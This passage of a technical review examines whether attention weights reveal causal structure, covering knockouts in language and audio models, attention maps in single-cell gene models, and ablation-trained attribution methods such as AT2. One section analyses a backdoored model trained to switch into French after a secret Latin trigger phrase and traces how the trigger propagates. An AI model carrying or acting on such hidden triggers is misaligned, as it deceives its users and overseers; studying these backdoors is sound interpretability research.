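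Which route matters can depend on the task. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct or Mediated?*, blocked links across five layers at a time in four models that process sound. For transcribing speech, the link from the answer to the audio was consistently important. For answering questions about a recording, the models depended more on the links from the prompt to the audio and from the answer to the prompt. The models often failed when the researchers joined two clips. MiMo-Audio answered only 40.7 per cent of questions about pairs of spoken commands correctly. Yet probes could often recover the relevant attributes of both clips from the prompt's vectors, so the failures were not simply due to missing information.

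### Blocking every reader of a position

A stricter test prevents all positions from reading the source, so that no token can relay its content. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, applied it to Gaperon-8B, a language model deliberately trained to switch from English to French after a specific three-word Latin trigger phrase. In a key-value knockout, they set the stored keys and values of the phrase's nine tokens to zero in chosen layers and measured the difference between the scores of French and English words.

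Blocking access to the phrase prevented the switch whenever the block started at the first layer, however many layers it covered. Blocking only late layers had no effect, because attention had already copied the information into the last position's residual stream. When access is blocked in every layer, the information cannot reach other positions, since feed-forward layers do not move information between them. This makes key-value knockout a better test of whether the model depends on anything from a position.

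This intervention is weaker evidence about which position depended on the phrase, because it also stops the phrase's tokens from getting information from one another. The model may therefore fail to combine those tokens rather than fail to pass the phrase's information on. The choice of replacement also matters. A key of zeros gives a score of 0, not minus infinity, so the position still receives some attention while contributing nothing, like the built-in sink that Xiao and colleagues tested.

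Replacing keys and values separately can show which of them carries an effect. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) did this for cached entries at one position in a model choosing a number. Exchanging only the values produced about 54 per cent of the output change produced by exchanging both, while exchanging only the keys produced about 14 per cent. Most of the effect here came from the content later positions received rather than how strongly they attended to it, although changing either keys or values can alter the queries in later layers.

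In Gaperon, probes failed to detect information that the model was using. Kulumba and colleagues trained probes to distinguish French from English. After a trigger that made the model switch to French, the probes classified the vector at the last position as English in many middle and late layers. However, corrupting that vector at any layer removed the switch. The model seems to carry the instruction in a form unlike ordinary French text. Corrupting the vector could also make the output incoherent, so the result does not show the effect of removing only the trigger information.

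### Controls for blocked links

Blocking almost any link might cause a large drop, so Floro and Benedetto (2026), in *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models*, compared the links they suspected with similar ones and with randomly chosen heads. Their prompts asked, for example, whether a festival should choose a Chinese or a Caucasian American presenter to speak on feng shui, with "either" as the third option. They defined binding strength as how much the model moved away from "either" when one person was culturally related to the topic, compared with when neither was.

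For each model, they used attention alone to select the two or three heads whose attention from the people to the cultural item best distinguished prompts with a related person from prompts without one. They then blocked the links from the related person to the item in those heads. In eight models, binding strength fell by 9.0 to 23.5 per cent.

Blocking the links from the unrelated person in the same heads did not weaken binding. In the four models trained to follow instructions, it strengthened binding by 5.3 to 5.9 per cent. For each of these four models, the researchers also made 100 random draws of heads from the same layers and blocked the related links in those heads. The average change was within 0.2 per cent of zero, and none of the 400 draws had as large an effect as the selected heads.

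The controls show that the choice of link and the choice of head both mattered. But the random heads are an easier comparison than they seem, because many may have given the blocked links so little weight that blocking them could have had almost no effect. A harder test would block equally strong links in heads that had not met the selection criterion. More than three quarters of the binding strength remained, so the selected links were one route among several.

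Floro and Benedetto selected the heads in instruction-trained models, but blocking the same links also reduced binding by 9.0 to 17.4 per cent in the four related base models, which had not received that training. The absolute reductions were small because binding in the base models was much weaker even before blocking.

### Attention weights and interventions in the same model

Selecting heads by attention worked in that study, but the study did not test whether heads with more attention generally have larger effects. *Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) compared attention weights with interventions in Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that chooses among labelled options. Each option has a name and a description, with a marker token in front. The model computes the option's score from the vector at its marker.

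To find out whether the model used the name or the description, Khan and colleagues attached each name to a different option's description. The option with the right description was still correct, but one version of Laya chose the one with the right name in 66.9 per cent of 320 questions. When the researchers blocked each marker's attention to its own option's name in layers 14 to 17 of 28, this rate fell to 16.2 per cent. Accuracy on the unaltered questions barely changed, falling from 90.3 to 90.0 per cent.

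Blocking the descriptions in the same layers had the opposite effect, raising the rate of following the name from 75.0 to 90.6 per cent on the half of the questions not used to choose components. Blocking other kinds of link, such as those from the markers to the question or the text, changed the rate by at most 5.9 percentage points in any four-layer window.

Khan and colleagues then asked whether attention weights would have predicted these results. Across 13 windows of four layers, the average attention from markers to names had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the drop caused by blocking those links. Across the model's 448 heads, a head's attention to names had a correlation of only 0.01 with the effect of removing it. They conclude that attention identified the important layers fairly well but the important heads poorly.

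The evidence for the layers is weaker than 0.73 suggests, because neighbouring windows share two layers and so are not independent. For the heads, the researchers instead replaced a head's whole output with its average, which removes what it read from every token, not just the name. Many heads in the same layers also read the names, and the largest effect of removing any one was 8.8 points, so other heads may have compensated. The correlation of 0.01 therefore shows that a head's attention to names did not predict the effect of removing that head alone. Testing whether it predicts how much a head relies on the name would require blocking attention to the name one head at a time.

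Blocking the links also damaged accuracy less than removing heads did. Removing the 80 heads with the largest effects lowered the rate of following the name from 75.0 to 29.4 per cent on the reserved questions, but it also lowered accuracy on all unaltered questions to 41.9 per cent. Blocking the links in layers 14 to 17 lowered the rate further, to 19.4 per cent, and left accuracy on the unaltered questions at 90.0 per cent.

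### Layer window, metric and redistributed weight

The size of a knockout's effect depends on which layers it covers. These are the results for the same version of Laya on all 320 altered questions:

| Layers in which markers could not read names | Questions on which the model followed the name |
|---|---|
| None | 66.9% |
| 16 only | about 26% |
| 12 to 15 | 56.6% |
| 14 to 17 | 16.2% |
| 18 to 21 | 51.6% |
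| All 28 | 3.8% |

Blocking one well-placed layer had a larger effect than blocking four layers just before it. But blocking a single layer can miss a real effect. In GPT-2, Geva and colleagues found no significant effect from blocking the relation in one layer at a time, but a clear effect from blocking it in wider windows. They suggest that the model processes the relation over several layers. *VLA-Trace* (2026), which studies models that control robots, blocks a route in every layer to test whether it is necessary, and in windows of three, five or seven layers to locate it. Wider windows locate a route less precisely and disrupt more of the model's ordinary processing.

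The measured effect also depends on the metric. Geva and colleagues report relative changes in probability, so a drop of 60 per cent could mean a fall from 0.9 to 0.36 or from 0.1 to 0.04. In log odds, the first drop is about 2.8 and the second about 1.0. As with ablations, neither drop necessarily changes the model's top choice, so a study that counts changed answers might find no effect.

Counting errors also misses links that make the correct answer less likely. In *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) measured changes in the log-probability of the correct answer to a visual puzzle. In one model, blocking attention to the worked examples raised that probability in early layers and lowered it after roughly layer 13. The researchers describe this result as exploratory because it comes from a selected prompt. But it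 shows why the direction of a change is worth reporting, and why opposite effects could cancel when attention is blocked across all layers.

Finally, a knockout redistributes the blocked weight among the remaining positions, as deleting a sink does. *PeekKV* (2026), a study of how to shrink the cache, derives the exact effect of removing one token. In the notation used earlier, with $o_i$ for the head's output and $u_j$ for the blocked position's value after the OV map, the output changes by

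$$\Delta o_i = \frac{a_{ij}}{1-a_{ij}}\,(o_i-u_j)$$

The fraction is about 0.11 for a weight of 0.1, 1 for a weight of 0.5, and 9 for a weight of 0.9. The change also depends on how much the blocked value differs from the output. If the two are nearly equal, blocking even a heavily weighted link can have little effect. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) makes this point about errors in the keys. A null result may therefore mean that other positions supplied the same information, not that the head made no use of the blocked one.

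Geva and colleagues describe setting a position's values to zero as having the same blocking effect as attention knockout, but only knockout redistributes the position's attention weight. If the first position is an attention sink, this redistribution could explain part of the drop they saw when they blocked it. Running both versions would help show whether the model needed the first position's content or only needed it to absorb attention.

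## Attention maps read as gene networks

Knockouts and ablations in language models test what an attention map shows about the model. Biologists have gone further and used attention maps to infer which genes control which others in living cells. For that inference to hold, the map must reflect how the model relates genes, and those relations must also exist in the cell.

### Genes as tokens

A cell makes RNA copies of the genes it is using. Single-cell sequencing counts these copies, and the count for each gene is called its expression. Geneformer and scGPT, two transformers trained on tens of millions of cells, treat a cell as a text and each gene as a token. Geneformer receives the rank of each gene's expression, while scGPT receives each gene's identity and expression value (*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, 2026).

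An attention map of such a model is a table with genes as its rows and columns, so it looks like a gene regulatory network. The links in a regulatory network run from proteins called transcription factors to the genes whose expression they raise or lower. The survey *Foundation models in omics research* says Geneformer's attention patterns suggest that the model's representations "implicitly reconstruct regulatory networks".

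The reasoning is plausible because these models learn by reconstructing missing or degraded expression data, and the level of a transcription factor helps to predict the level of its targets. But one gene can help to predict another without regulating it. Suppose gene C switches on both A and B. Cells with a lot of A then also have a lot of B, so attending to A would help a model predict B. The attention map would describe the model accurately, but lowering A in a real cell would leave B unchanged.

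A strong link between two genes can therefore support three different claims: that attention carries some information about the genes, that this information concerns regulation, and that the model needs it for its predictions.

### Comparing attention with knocked-down genes

In a February preprint, *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, Kendiukhov (2026) tested attention maps from both models in 37 analyses. A revised version, *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability* (Kendiukhov, 2026), appeared in July. It distinguishes recovering known regulatory links from predicting what happens when an experimenter changes a gene's expression.

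For known links, Kendiukhov mainly used TRRUST, a database of transcription factors and their targets. For the second task, the main data came from an experiment that lowered the expression of 2,024 genes, one at a time, in more than 640,000 K562 cells. Kendiukhov scored each pair of genes by averaging attention over a layer's heads and 2,000 unaltered cells, then checked whether the genes with the highest scores were the ones whose expression had changed. Kendiukhov measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one. AUROC is 0.5 for chance and 1 for a perfect ranking.

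For comparison, Kendiukhov used the correlation between two genes' expression and three simple statistics for the possible target alone: its average expression, its variance, and how often its count was zero. The table gives the results for Geneformer in K562 and in RPE1, a retinal cell line.

| Score used to predict which genes change | K562 | RPE1 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.704 | 0.747 |
| Correlation | 0.703 | 0.658 |
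| Target's variance | 0.881 | 0.866 |
| All three target statistics | 0.895 | 0.942 |
| Change from adding attention to these statistics | −0.0004 | +0.0001 |

The attention scores come from layer 13 in K562, a layer Kendiukhov had chosen in advance using brain cells, and from layer 15 in RPE1. The K562 variance figure covers 151 altered genes, and the other figures cover 280.

Ranking genes by variance gives the same list whichever gene the experimenter altered, so the ranking contains no information about which genes regulate which others. It still clearly beat attention. Kendiukhov explains that changes are easier to detect in highly expressed and highly variable genes, so a score does well on the task mostly by identifying genes that change easily.

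This also accounts for RPE1, where attention beat correlation. When Kendiukhov compared genes that changed with unchanged genes of similar average expression, variance and zero counts, attention's AUROC in RPE1 fell to 0.568, about the same as correlation's 0.561. Attention's lead also depended on which genes were ranked. For 418 of the altered genes, attention scored lower than correlation (0.699 against 0.723) when the ranking covered about 3,300 genes, but higher (0.762 against 0.593) when it covered only the 2,000 most variable. In a smaller K562 experiment that raised gene expression instead of lowering it, attention scored 0.55 and correlation 0.65.

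A method that could not detect regulation would produce the same null result. To check for this, Kendiukhov simulated cells with a known regulatory network, and adding the pairwise scores raised the AUROC by 0.45 to 0.52. But the simulation made variance uninformative by design, so it shows only that the method detects strong links between genes. The method might still miss weak ones in real data, where variance predicts so much. The experiment may also miss a real regulatory link if the cell compensates for the change. The results are strong evidence against using these attention scores to predict the effects of altering a gene, but weaker evidence that attention contains no information about regulation.

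### Co-expression, regulation and popular genes

The preprint's title comes from a comparison of attention with two kinds of relationship between genes. In both models, attention had a correlation of 0.31 to 0.42 with co-expression, the tendency of two genes' expression levels to rise and fall together, but only −0.01 to 0.02 with known regulation. Attention carried information about genes, but none about regulation in this test.

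A layer-by-layer analysis of the larger Geneformer gave different results. First-layer attention was best at identifying genes whose proteins interact, with an AUROC of 0.64. Later layers were better at recovering TRRUST links, reaching 0.75 in layer 15, compared with 0.65 for correlation. About 97 per cent of the association between attention and TRRUST links remained after Kendiukhov controlled for co-expression, so co-expression can't fully explain it.

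Most of the signal disappeared when Kendiukhov instead removed the part of each attention score that gene-level expression statistics could predict. In RPE1, the AUROC fell from 0.722 to 0.527, losing about 88 per cent of its margin above chance. In K562, it fell from 0.66 to 0.54 for TRRUST links, losing about 76 per cent. The same adjustment reduced correlation's margin by only about 9 per cent in K562 and increased it in RPE1.

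The 97 per cent and 76 per cent figures are compatible because one adjustment controls for co-expression, a property of gene pairs, and the other controls for variance, a property of single genes. If a map's scores are high for every pair that includes a highly variable gene, controlling for co-expression may change little, but controlling for variance will remove much of the signal. According to the preprint's supplement, the main confounder is gene-level features rather than co-expression. The title of the July version reflects this conclusion.

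Reference databases add a similar problem, because they list some genes far more often than others. Kendiukhov shuffled the known links while keeping each gene's number of links the same. In K562 cells, attention had an AUROC of 0.63 on the shuffled networks, close to its 0.66 on the real one. Much of its apparent success therefore came from giving high scores to frequently listed genes, rather than from matching regulators with the right targets.

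Attention maps still contain some evidence of regulation. Kendiukhov examined nine transcription factors with at least four known targets each. Attention in layer 17 ranked the targets of all nine better than chance, with an average AUROC of 0.672. In RPE1 cells, the average over 54 transcription factors was only 0.559, and individual scores varied widely.

Attention maps with a high AUROC may still not yield a usable network. In one set of scGPT maps of kidney tissue, the AUROC for TRRUST links rose from 0.86 to 0.93 as the number of cells grew from 200 to 3,000. But only 51 of about 3.7 million possible pairs were known links, so even at 0.93, roughly 250,000 other pairs score higher than a known link on average. Networks built from the 100 strongest links of each gene recovered almost none of the known links, and recovery worsened with more cells. Some of the other pairs may be real links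 missing from TRRUST, but a researcher couldn't tell which.

Kendiukhov suggests that pooling different kinds of cells dilutes links that exist in only one kind, much as averaging over heads can hide a sharp pattern. Kendiukhov proposes grouping similar cells, scoring gene pairs within each group, and combining the results, and reports up to 1.85 times better recovery of known links. However, a gain of that size also appears in the preprint's simulations, and a gain of 1.16 times in real blood cells was not significant after correction for multiple tests. With Geneformer's real attention maps, grouping raised the AUROC by at most 0.06, and not at all in layer 13.

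### Removing the heads ranked as regulatory

To find out whether any heads were needed, Kendiukhov ranked Geneformer's 324 heads by how well their attention recovered TRRUST links and set the outputs of the top heads to zero. The AUROC for predicting changed genes in K562 was 0.704 before the ablation, 0.703 without the top 20 heads and 0.701 without the top 50. Neither drop was significant. Removing 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697, a small but highly significant drop. Kendiukhov concludes that the "regulatory" heads are less important causally than random ones.

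The comparison with random heads is less clear than it seems. According to the preprint's list of tests, removing 50 random heads lowered the AUROC by only 0.0002, which was not significant. If random heads mattered more in general, removing 50 should have done more harm than removing 20. The harm probably depended on which heads the random draw included. As in language models, the remaining heads may also have compensated for the missing ones.

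A more serious problem is that Kendiukhov calculated the AUROC from attention scores, not from Geneformer's predictions of gene expression. The ablation therefore tested whether the damaged model's attention map still matched the experiment in real cells, not whether the model needed the heads for its own task.

The order of the layers may also explain some of the null results. Removing all the heads in layer 14 left the AUROC exactly unchanged, as did removing the feed-forward parts of layers 13 to 15. The starting AUROC of 0.704 matches the earlier result for attention in layer 13. If the scores again came from that layer, these removals could not have changed them, because the removed parts all run after layer 13 computes its attention. Removing the feed-forward part of layer 8, which runs earlier, did lower the AUROC. Attention in the late layers recovered TRRUST links best, so many of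 the heads ranked as regulatory may also run too late to affect the AUROC.

One check did measure the model's own output. Kendiukhov replaced the attention weights in the ten top-ranked heads with uniform ones, which shifted the output scores 23 times as much as doing the same to ten random heads. Kendiukhov uses this to show that the interventions had a real effect on the model. The result also suggests that Geneformer's output depended more on attention in the "regulatory" heads than in random ones, but it doesn't show whether the predictions got worse.

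The July version added a test of how well scGPT's remaining attention recovered TRRUST links after heads were removed. Removing the top 20 heads did lower the AUROC, by 0.039 in immune tissue, 0.046 in kidney and 0.101 in brain. Removing 20 random heads lowered it by an average of 0.063, 0.077 and 0.067 respectively, with large differences between draws. The top-ranked heads were thus no more important than others for the map's agreement with TRRUST. Whether either model needs regulatory information in its attention to predict expression remains largely untested.

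### The case for attention-based networks

Supporters of these models point out that older methods need a lot of data from the tissue being studied. *Scaling and quantization of large-scale foundation model enables resource-efficient predictions*, by Geneformer's developers, argues that this requirement holds back research on rare diseases and on tissues that are hard to sample. A model pretrained on millions of other cells could apply what it has learned about gene networks to these cases.

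Kalfon, Samaran and colleagues (2025) designed *scPRINT* to infer gene networks and trained it on more than 50 million cells. In one training task, the model restores an expression profile from reduced counts, because the researchers expect a good gene network to help with this. To extract a network, they averaged the attention of all heads, or only of the heads that best matched known links. They chose these heads using half of Omnipath, a database of about 90,000 gene connections, and one cell type from each dataset, then applied the same heads to the other cell types.

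Kalfon and colleagues compared the resulting networks with those from scGPT, Geneformer and two methods that do not use transformers, on 26 cell types from kidney, retina and colon. They report that scPRINT did best on most of their benchmarks. In a test with simulated cells, only scPRINT recovered meaningful links. They think this may be because it had already learned common gene connections from its training data.

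These results support the claim that attention can contain information about known gene connections. Selecting heads on one half of a database and testing them on the other guards against simple overfitting. But outperforming other network methods is not enough to show regulation, since attention also outperformed correlation in RPE1 and yet added no information beyond the target gene's own statistics. Splitting the database does not solve this problem, because genes with many known connections can appear in both halves. Omnipath's links are also not specific to a cell type, so agreement with them can't show that a network describes the cell type it came from.

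The competing methods are weak too. On 500 brain cells, Kendiukhov found AUROCs of 0.524 for attention, 0.521 for correlation and 0.523 for GENIE3, a widely used network method. Attention took 0.1 seconds to extract, while the dedicated methods took at least 89 seconds. Attention may be a reasonable and fast way to generate hypotheses that a laboratory will test anyway.

Supporters can also cite a report by Geneformer's developers, in *Current opinions on large cellular models*, that the model led them to a previously unknown transcription factor in heart muscle cells, which they confirmed in the laboratory. This is evidence that the model's predictions can be useful, but they could be useful even if its attention map were not a regulatory network.

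The models themselves may also have learned little about gene regulation. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* examined the residual streams of Geneformer and scGPT instead of their attention. It found extensive information about co-expression and biological pathways but little about which genes regulate which, and it recommends training models on the results of altering genes. Such data could distinguish gene A regulating gene B from gene C regulating both, because lowering A's expression changes B's only in the first case.

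In *Central Dogma Transformer II*, Ota (2026) trained a model on data of this kind from K562 cells. According to the preprint, Ota founded a company that is developing applications of the model. For GFI1B, a gene for a transcription factor, the model recovered the regulatory network with a 6.6-fold enrichment over chance. Chance is an easy standard, because some genes change readily whichever gene an experimenter alters. A stricter test would be whether the attention map identifies GFI1B's targets better than a list of the most variable genes does.

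## Predicting the effect of removing text from attention weights

Attention weights can be good predictors of how a model's response would change if part of its input were missing, even though Geneformer's attention scores were poor predictors of experiments on real cells. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) presents a method called Attribution with Attention (AT2), which makes these predictions by giving each attention head its own coefficient and fitting the coefficients to real ablations.

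### Attribution by ablation

Suppose a model answers a question about a long document, and a user wants to know which sentences led to the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues count a piece of text as influential if removing it makes the model less likely to produce the same response. A common way to measure this is to remove random sets of pieces, record the response's probability each time, and fit a simple formula, called a surrogate model, to the results. Let $v_s$ be 1 if piece $s$ stays in the text and 0 if it is missing. A linear surrogate predicts the probability, up to a constant, as

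$$\hat{f}(v) = \sum_s w_s v_s$$

The fitted $w_s$ is the attribution score of piece $s$. These scores apply only to one response to one document, so a researcher must repeat the ablations for every new response. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 32 to 256 ablations per example for this method.

### One coefficient for each head

AT2 calculates $w_s$ from attention weights instead of fitting it separately for each response. Let $A_{lh}(s)$ be the total attention that head $h$ in layer $l$ gives to the tokens of piece $s$, averaged over the tokens of the response. The score is

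$$w_s = \sum_{l,h} \theta_{lh}\,A_{lh}(s)$$

where $\theta_{lh}$ is the head's coefficient. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so AT2 learns 1,024 numbers for it. Training has four steps:

1. Let the model respond to a training example, and store its attention weights.
2. Mask each piece of the context with probability 1/2, so that the model cannot attend to it in any layer or head, and record the new probability of the original response.
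3. Repeat this with 32 random masks for each of 2,000 examples.
4. Adjust the coefficients until the predictions correlate as strongly as possible with the measured probabilities, expressed as log odds.

The ablations cost about 64,000 runs of the model. To score a new response, AT2 needs only the attention weights and the stored coefficients.

Suppose head A gives weights of 0.5 and 0.1 to two sentences, while head B gives them 0.1 and 0.7. Averaging the heads gives 0.3 and 0.4, so the second sentence ranks first. But if training has given head A a coefficient of 4 and head B a coefficient of 0.5, the weighted sums are 2.05 and 0.75, so the first sentence ranks first.

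### How AT2 compared with other methods

Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluated the scores with two measures. The top-5 drop is how much the log-probability of the response falls when the five highest-scoring pieces are removed. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) covers all the pieces. It is the rank correlation, across many random ablations, between the summed scores of the remaining pieces and the measured probability of the response.

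The experiments tested Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini on news summaries and three question-answering datasets, with 400 examples from each. They also tested DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and traced its final responses back to that reasoning.

AT2 performed about as well as separate surrogates that used many ablations for each example. It consistently did better than gradients and better than averaging attention over all heads. Averaging attention did poorly on Phi-3.5-mini, where AT2 still matched the surrogates. Coefficients trained on a general dataset worked about as well as coefficients trained on the test task.

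An example from Phi-3.5-mini suggests why averaging attention weights over heads fails. After reading a match report, the model wrote that a kicker had made field goals of 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head in layer 19 attended strongly to these three distances in the report, while two others attended to seemingly unrelated words. The token with the highest average over all heads seemed arbitrary. *AttnTrace* (2025), which traces responses to misleading or malicious text in the context, also found that averaging attention weights gave sub-optimal results.

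A head's attention pattern may not show how much the model depends on that head. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) compared two heads in the first layer of a transformer for tabular data. Their attention was about equally concentrated, but only one had a large effect when removed.

Once trained, AT2 took less than half as long as a single run of Llama-3.1-8B. Compared with a surrogate that needs 32 runs per response, it would save enough computation to make up for its training after about 2,000 responses. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used AT2 to shorten the context in HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require information from two of several passages. Keeping only the passages that AT2 scored highest improved the answers more than selecting passages by average attention or by a surrogate with 32 ablations.

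### Prediction and cause

AT2 gets all its information about a new response from attention weights. Its success is therefore good evidence that individual heads' attention weights help predict which parts of the text the response depends on. Serrano and Smith had found that gradients were a better guide than attention in recurrent classifiers, but those classifiers had no separate heads to choose between.

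The causal evidence still comes from the ablations. Before training, all the coefficients are equal, so AT2 is the same as averaging over heads. Any improvement over that average therefore comes from training on measured ablation effects. The top-5 drop and LDS, which test AT2's predictions, also require ablations.

A large coefficient doesn't show that the model needs the head, because AT2 masks text and never removes a head. A head can be a good predictor because it attends to the same words as the heads that supply the answer. In GPT-2 small, for example, head 10.7's attention to "Mary" could help predict that the answer depends on that word, even though the head lowers the word's score. AT2 can therefore work even though Khan and colleagues found almost no correlation between a head's attention to names and the effect of removing the head.

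AT2's coefficient for a head corrects for that head's typical relation to the response, but it is the same for every token the head reads, whereas contribution weights account for the length and direction of each value vector. AT2 may also miss information that travels through relay tokens. Its masks hide a piece of text from the whole model, but its features include only direct attention from the response to that piece. A piece that affects the response mainly through other tokens could therefore have a large ablation effect but a low score.

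### Images in reasoning models

Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, extended this approach to models that reason about images. They grouped similar patches of each image into regions, usually 16 to 128 per image. They then masked random sets of regions and fitted one coefficient per head to predict the change in the log-probability of the generated text. Their method, vStream, scores the regions for each step of the reasoning while the model generates the next step.

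The table gives average results for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on maths, science, documents, code and general questions. AttnLRP passes credit for the output backwards through the network, and TAM uses the model's intermediate activations.

| Method | LDS | Top-5 drop | Seconds per 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Average attention | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.020 |
| Input gradients | 0.64 | 0.76 | 2.80 |
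| AttnLRP | 0.71 | 0.89 | 2.60 |
| TAM | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.90 |
| vStream | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.024 |

A top-5 drop of 1.00 means masking the five highest-scoring regions reduced the probability of the text to about 37 per cent of its original value. When regions were scored by average attention, the probability fell to about 75 per cent. In the other three models, vStream had an average LDS of 0.70, compared with 0.40 or 0.41 for average attention.

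Random scores had an LDS of 0.31 even though they contain no information about the image. This is probably because the scores are positive, so their sum falls as more regions are removed, and the probability of the text usually falls too. Average attention was only slightly better than chance on this measure, and vStream's 0.72 is less impressive than it would be if chance were 0.

### Interactions that a linear score misses

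Both methods add up separate scores for each piece of text or image region. This fails when the effect of one piece depends on whether another is present, as in the two logic gates described earlier. Suppose two sentences in a document contain the same fact, and the log odds of the response are 4 if at least one of them is present and −2 if neither is. In another document, the response needs both sentences, so the log odds are 4 only when both are present. The table shows the best linear fit to each case when all four combinations are equally common.

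| Sentences present | Either is enough | Linear fit | Both are needed | Linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 4 | 5.5 | 4 | 2.5 |
| One | 4 | 2.5 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Neither | −2 | −0.5 | −2 | −3.5 |

Each sentence gets a score of 3 in both documents, but removing one from the full text has no effect in the first and lowers the log odds by 6 in the second. The predictions correlate at 0.82 with the true values in both cases, so predictions can be seriously wrong about what the response needs despite a high correlation. AT2 cannot avoid this error by analyzing the attention weights more closely, because it calculates them once, with the full text present, and then adds up fixed scores.

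The image models show signs of such interactions. Kang and colleagues also tested feature ablation, which directly measures the effect of masking each region. If these effects simply added up, we would expect them to predict the effects of masking combinations of regions almost perfectly, but feature ablation's average LDS was 0.72, close to vStream's 0.70.

Replacing the linear formula with a small neural network raised the share of variance explained only from 0.65 to 0.67, although the largest network had 295,424 parameters instead of 1,152. This suggests that combining heads in a more complicated way adds little. The result is weaker evidence about whether interactions between regions matter, because the published training algorithm scores each region separately and then adds the scores. If the larger networks followed the same algorithm, they could not represent such interactions either.

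A similar problem arises when the model already knows what the text says. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) gives the example of a passage that correctly describes a command in a programming library. If the model learned the command in training, it can give the same answer without the passage. The passage then gets a low score even though it supports the answer.

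Trinh and colleagues tested four attribution methods on models before and after fine-tuning them on some of the relevant material. For Llama 3 8B, agreement between the rankings before and after fine-tuning was only 0.36 to 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, although fine-tuning may have changed more than the model's knowledge of that material. Even before fine-tuning, a piece of the context could be useful without being necessary. When the model received only the piece that one method, TokenShapley, ranked highest, it achieved 46 per cent of the accuracy gain from the full context. Removing that piece from the full context lost only 6 per cent of the gain.

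AT2 probably has the same weakness, although it was not one of the four methods, because it learns to predict the same kind of removal effect. The top-5 drop and LDS would not reveal this weakness, since they also measure what happens when text is missing. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also distinguish text that influences a response from text that supports it. A low score therefore does not justify discarding a passage that a reader needs to verify the answer.

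### Attention over layers instead of words

Javadov (2026), in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, compared weights with causal effects in Attention Residuals, a transformer design that applies attention to the outputs of earlier layers rather than to words. In an ordinary transformer, the residual stream adds every layer's output with a weight of 1. Attention Residuals instead uses a softmax to divide the weight among them, so a researcher can read off how much each part of the model draws on each earlier stage.

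Javadov studied a model with 0.6 billion parameters and 28 layers, which combines the outputs of earlier layers into blocks. The model read a short list of names paired with words and chose the word for one name from four options. It got 54 per cent right. Javadov removed one kind of earlier output at a time, rescaled the remaining weights to sum to 1, and measured the drop in the log-probability of the right answer.

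| Earlier output | Weight in attention parts | Drop when removed | Weight in feed-forward parts | Drop when removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input vectors | 0.195 | 0.13 | 0.228 | 6.38 |
| Most recent complete block | 0.099 | 0.02 | 0.085 | 0.06 |
| Older blocks | 0.368 | 1.89 | 0.083 | −0.19 |
| Current block | 0.338 | 2.44 | 0.603 | 1.25 |

Removing whatever had the largest weight did not have the largest effect in either part of the model. In the feed-forward parts, removing the input vectors did five times as much damage as removing the current block, although the input vectors had less than half the weight.

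Some of this mismatch may come from averaging. The table averages the weights over all layers, but nearly all the effect of the input vectors came from the first third of the layers, where fewer earlier outputs share the weight. The weights also come only from the last token of correctly answered questions, whereas the ablations covered all questions. Comparing weights and effects layer by layer might show better agreement.

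The weights can also reflect nothing the model has learned. In a control experiment, Javadov loaded an ordinary model into the new design and set the weights by a fixed rule. The current block received 0.840 of the weight on average, whatever the text contained.

These results count against treating the largest weight as the largest cause, but they do not contradict AT2, because Javadov used the average weights directly and did not fit coefficients to the ablations. A learned predictor could give the input vectors a large coefficient in the early feed-forward parts and the most recent complete block a coefficient near zero. Whether such a predictor would work on new prompts is unknown. The study covers only one trained model of this design and one artificial task.

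### When to trust a predictor on new data

The tests on new tasks are encouraging if the training data are varied. When Kang and colleagues trained vStream for Qwen3-VL only on maths, its LDS on documents was 0.54, compared with 0.42 for average attention and 0.70 for vStream trained on documents. Training on a mixture of all five tasks raised vStream's LDS on documents to 0.74. On radiology images, which were not part of its training, vStream had an LDS of 0.67, while average attention had 0.41.

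Kang and colleagues trained vStream only on examples that the model had answered correctly. When the model's reasoning led to a wrong answer, the predicted effects matched the measured ones less closely about a fifth of the way through the reasoning. A predictor may therefore be least reliable when someone is trying to find out why a model made a mistake.

The coefficients are also specific to one model. Fine-tuning can change which heads are informative or, as Pruthi and colleagues showed, train a model to use words while giving them almost no attention. Anyone who updates a model should therefore retest the old coefficients before relying on them.

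We should trust a learned predictor on new data only after it has predicted the effects of fresh ablations on a sample of that data. With 100 responses and 32 ablations each, this takes 3,200 runs, a twentieth of the number used to train AT2. The sample should include wrong answers if the predictor will be used to explain them. We should also compare the results with those from random scores and average attention. Even if the predictor does well, its scores are better for ranking pieces of text than for estimating the size of their effects, because training rewards correlation.

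Checking the prediction directly for a single important response takes little compute. One run without the highest-scoring pieces of text measures how much the response depends on them together, and another with only those pieces tests whether they are enough to produce it.
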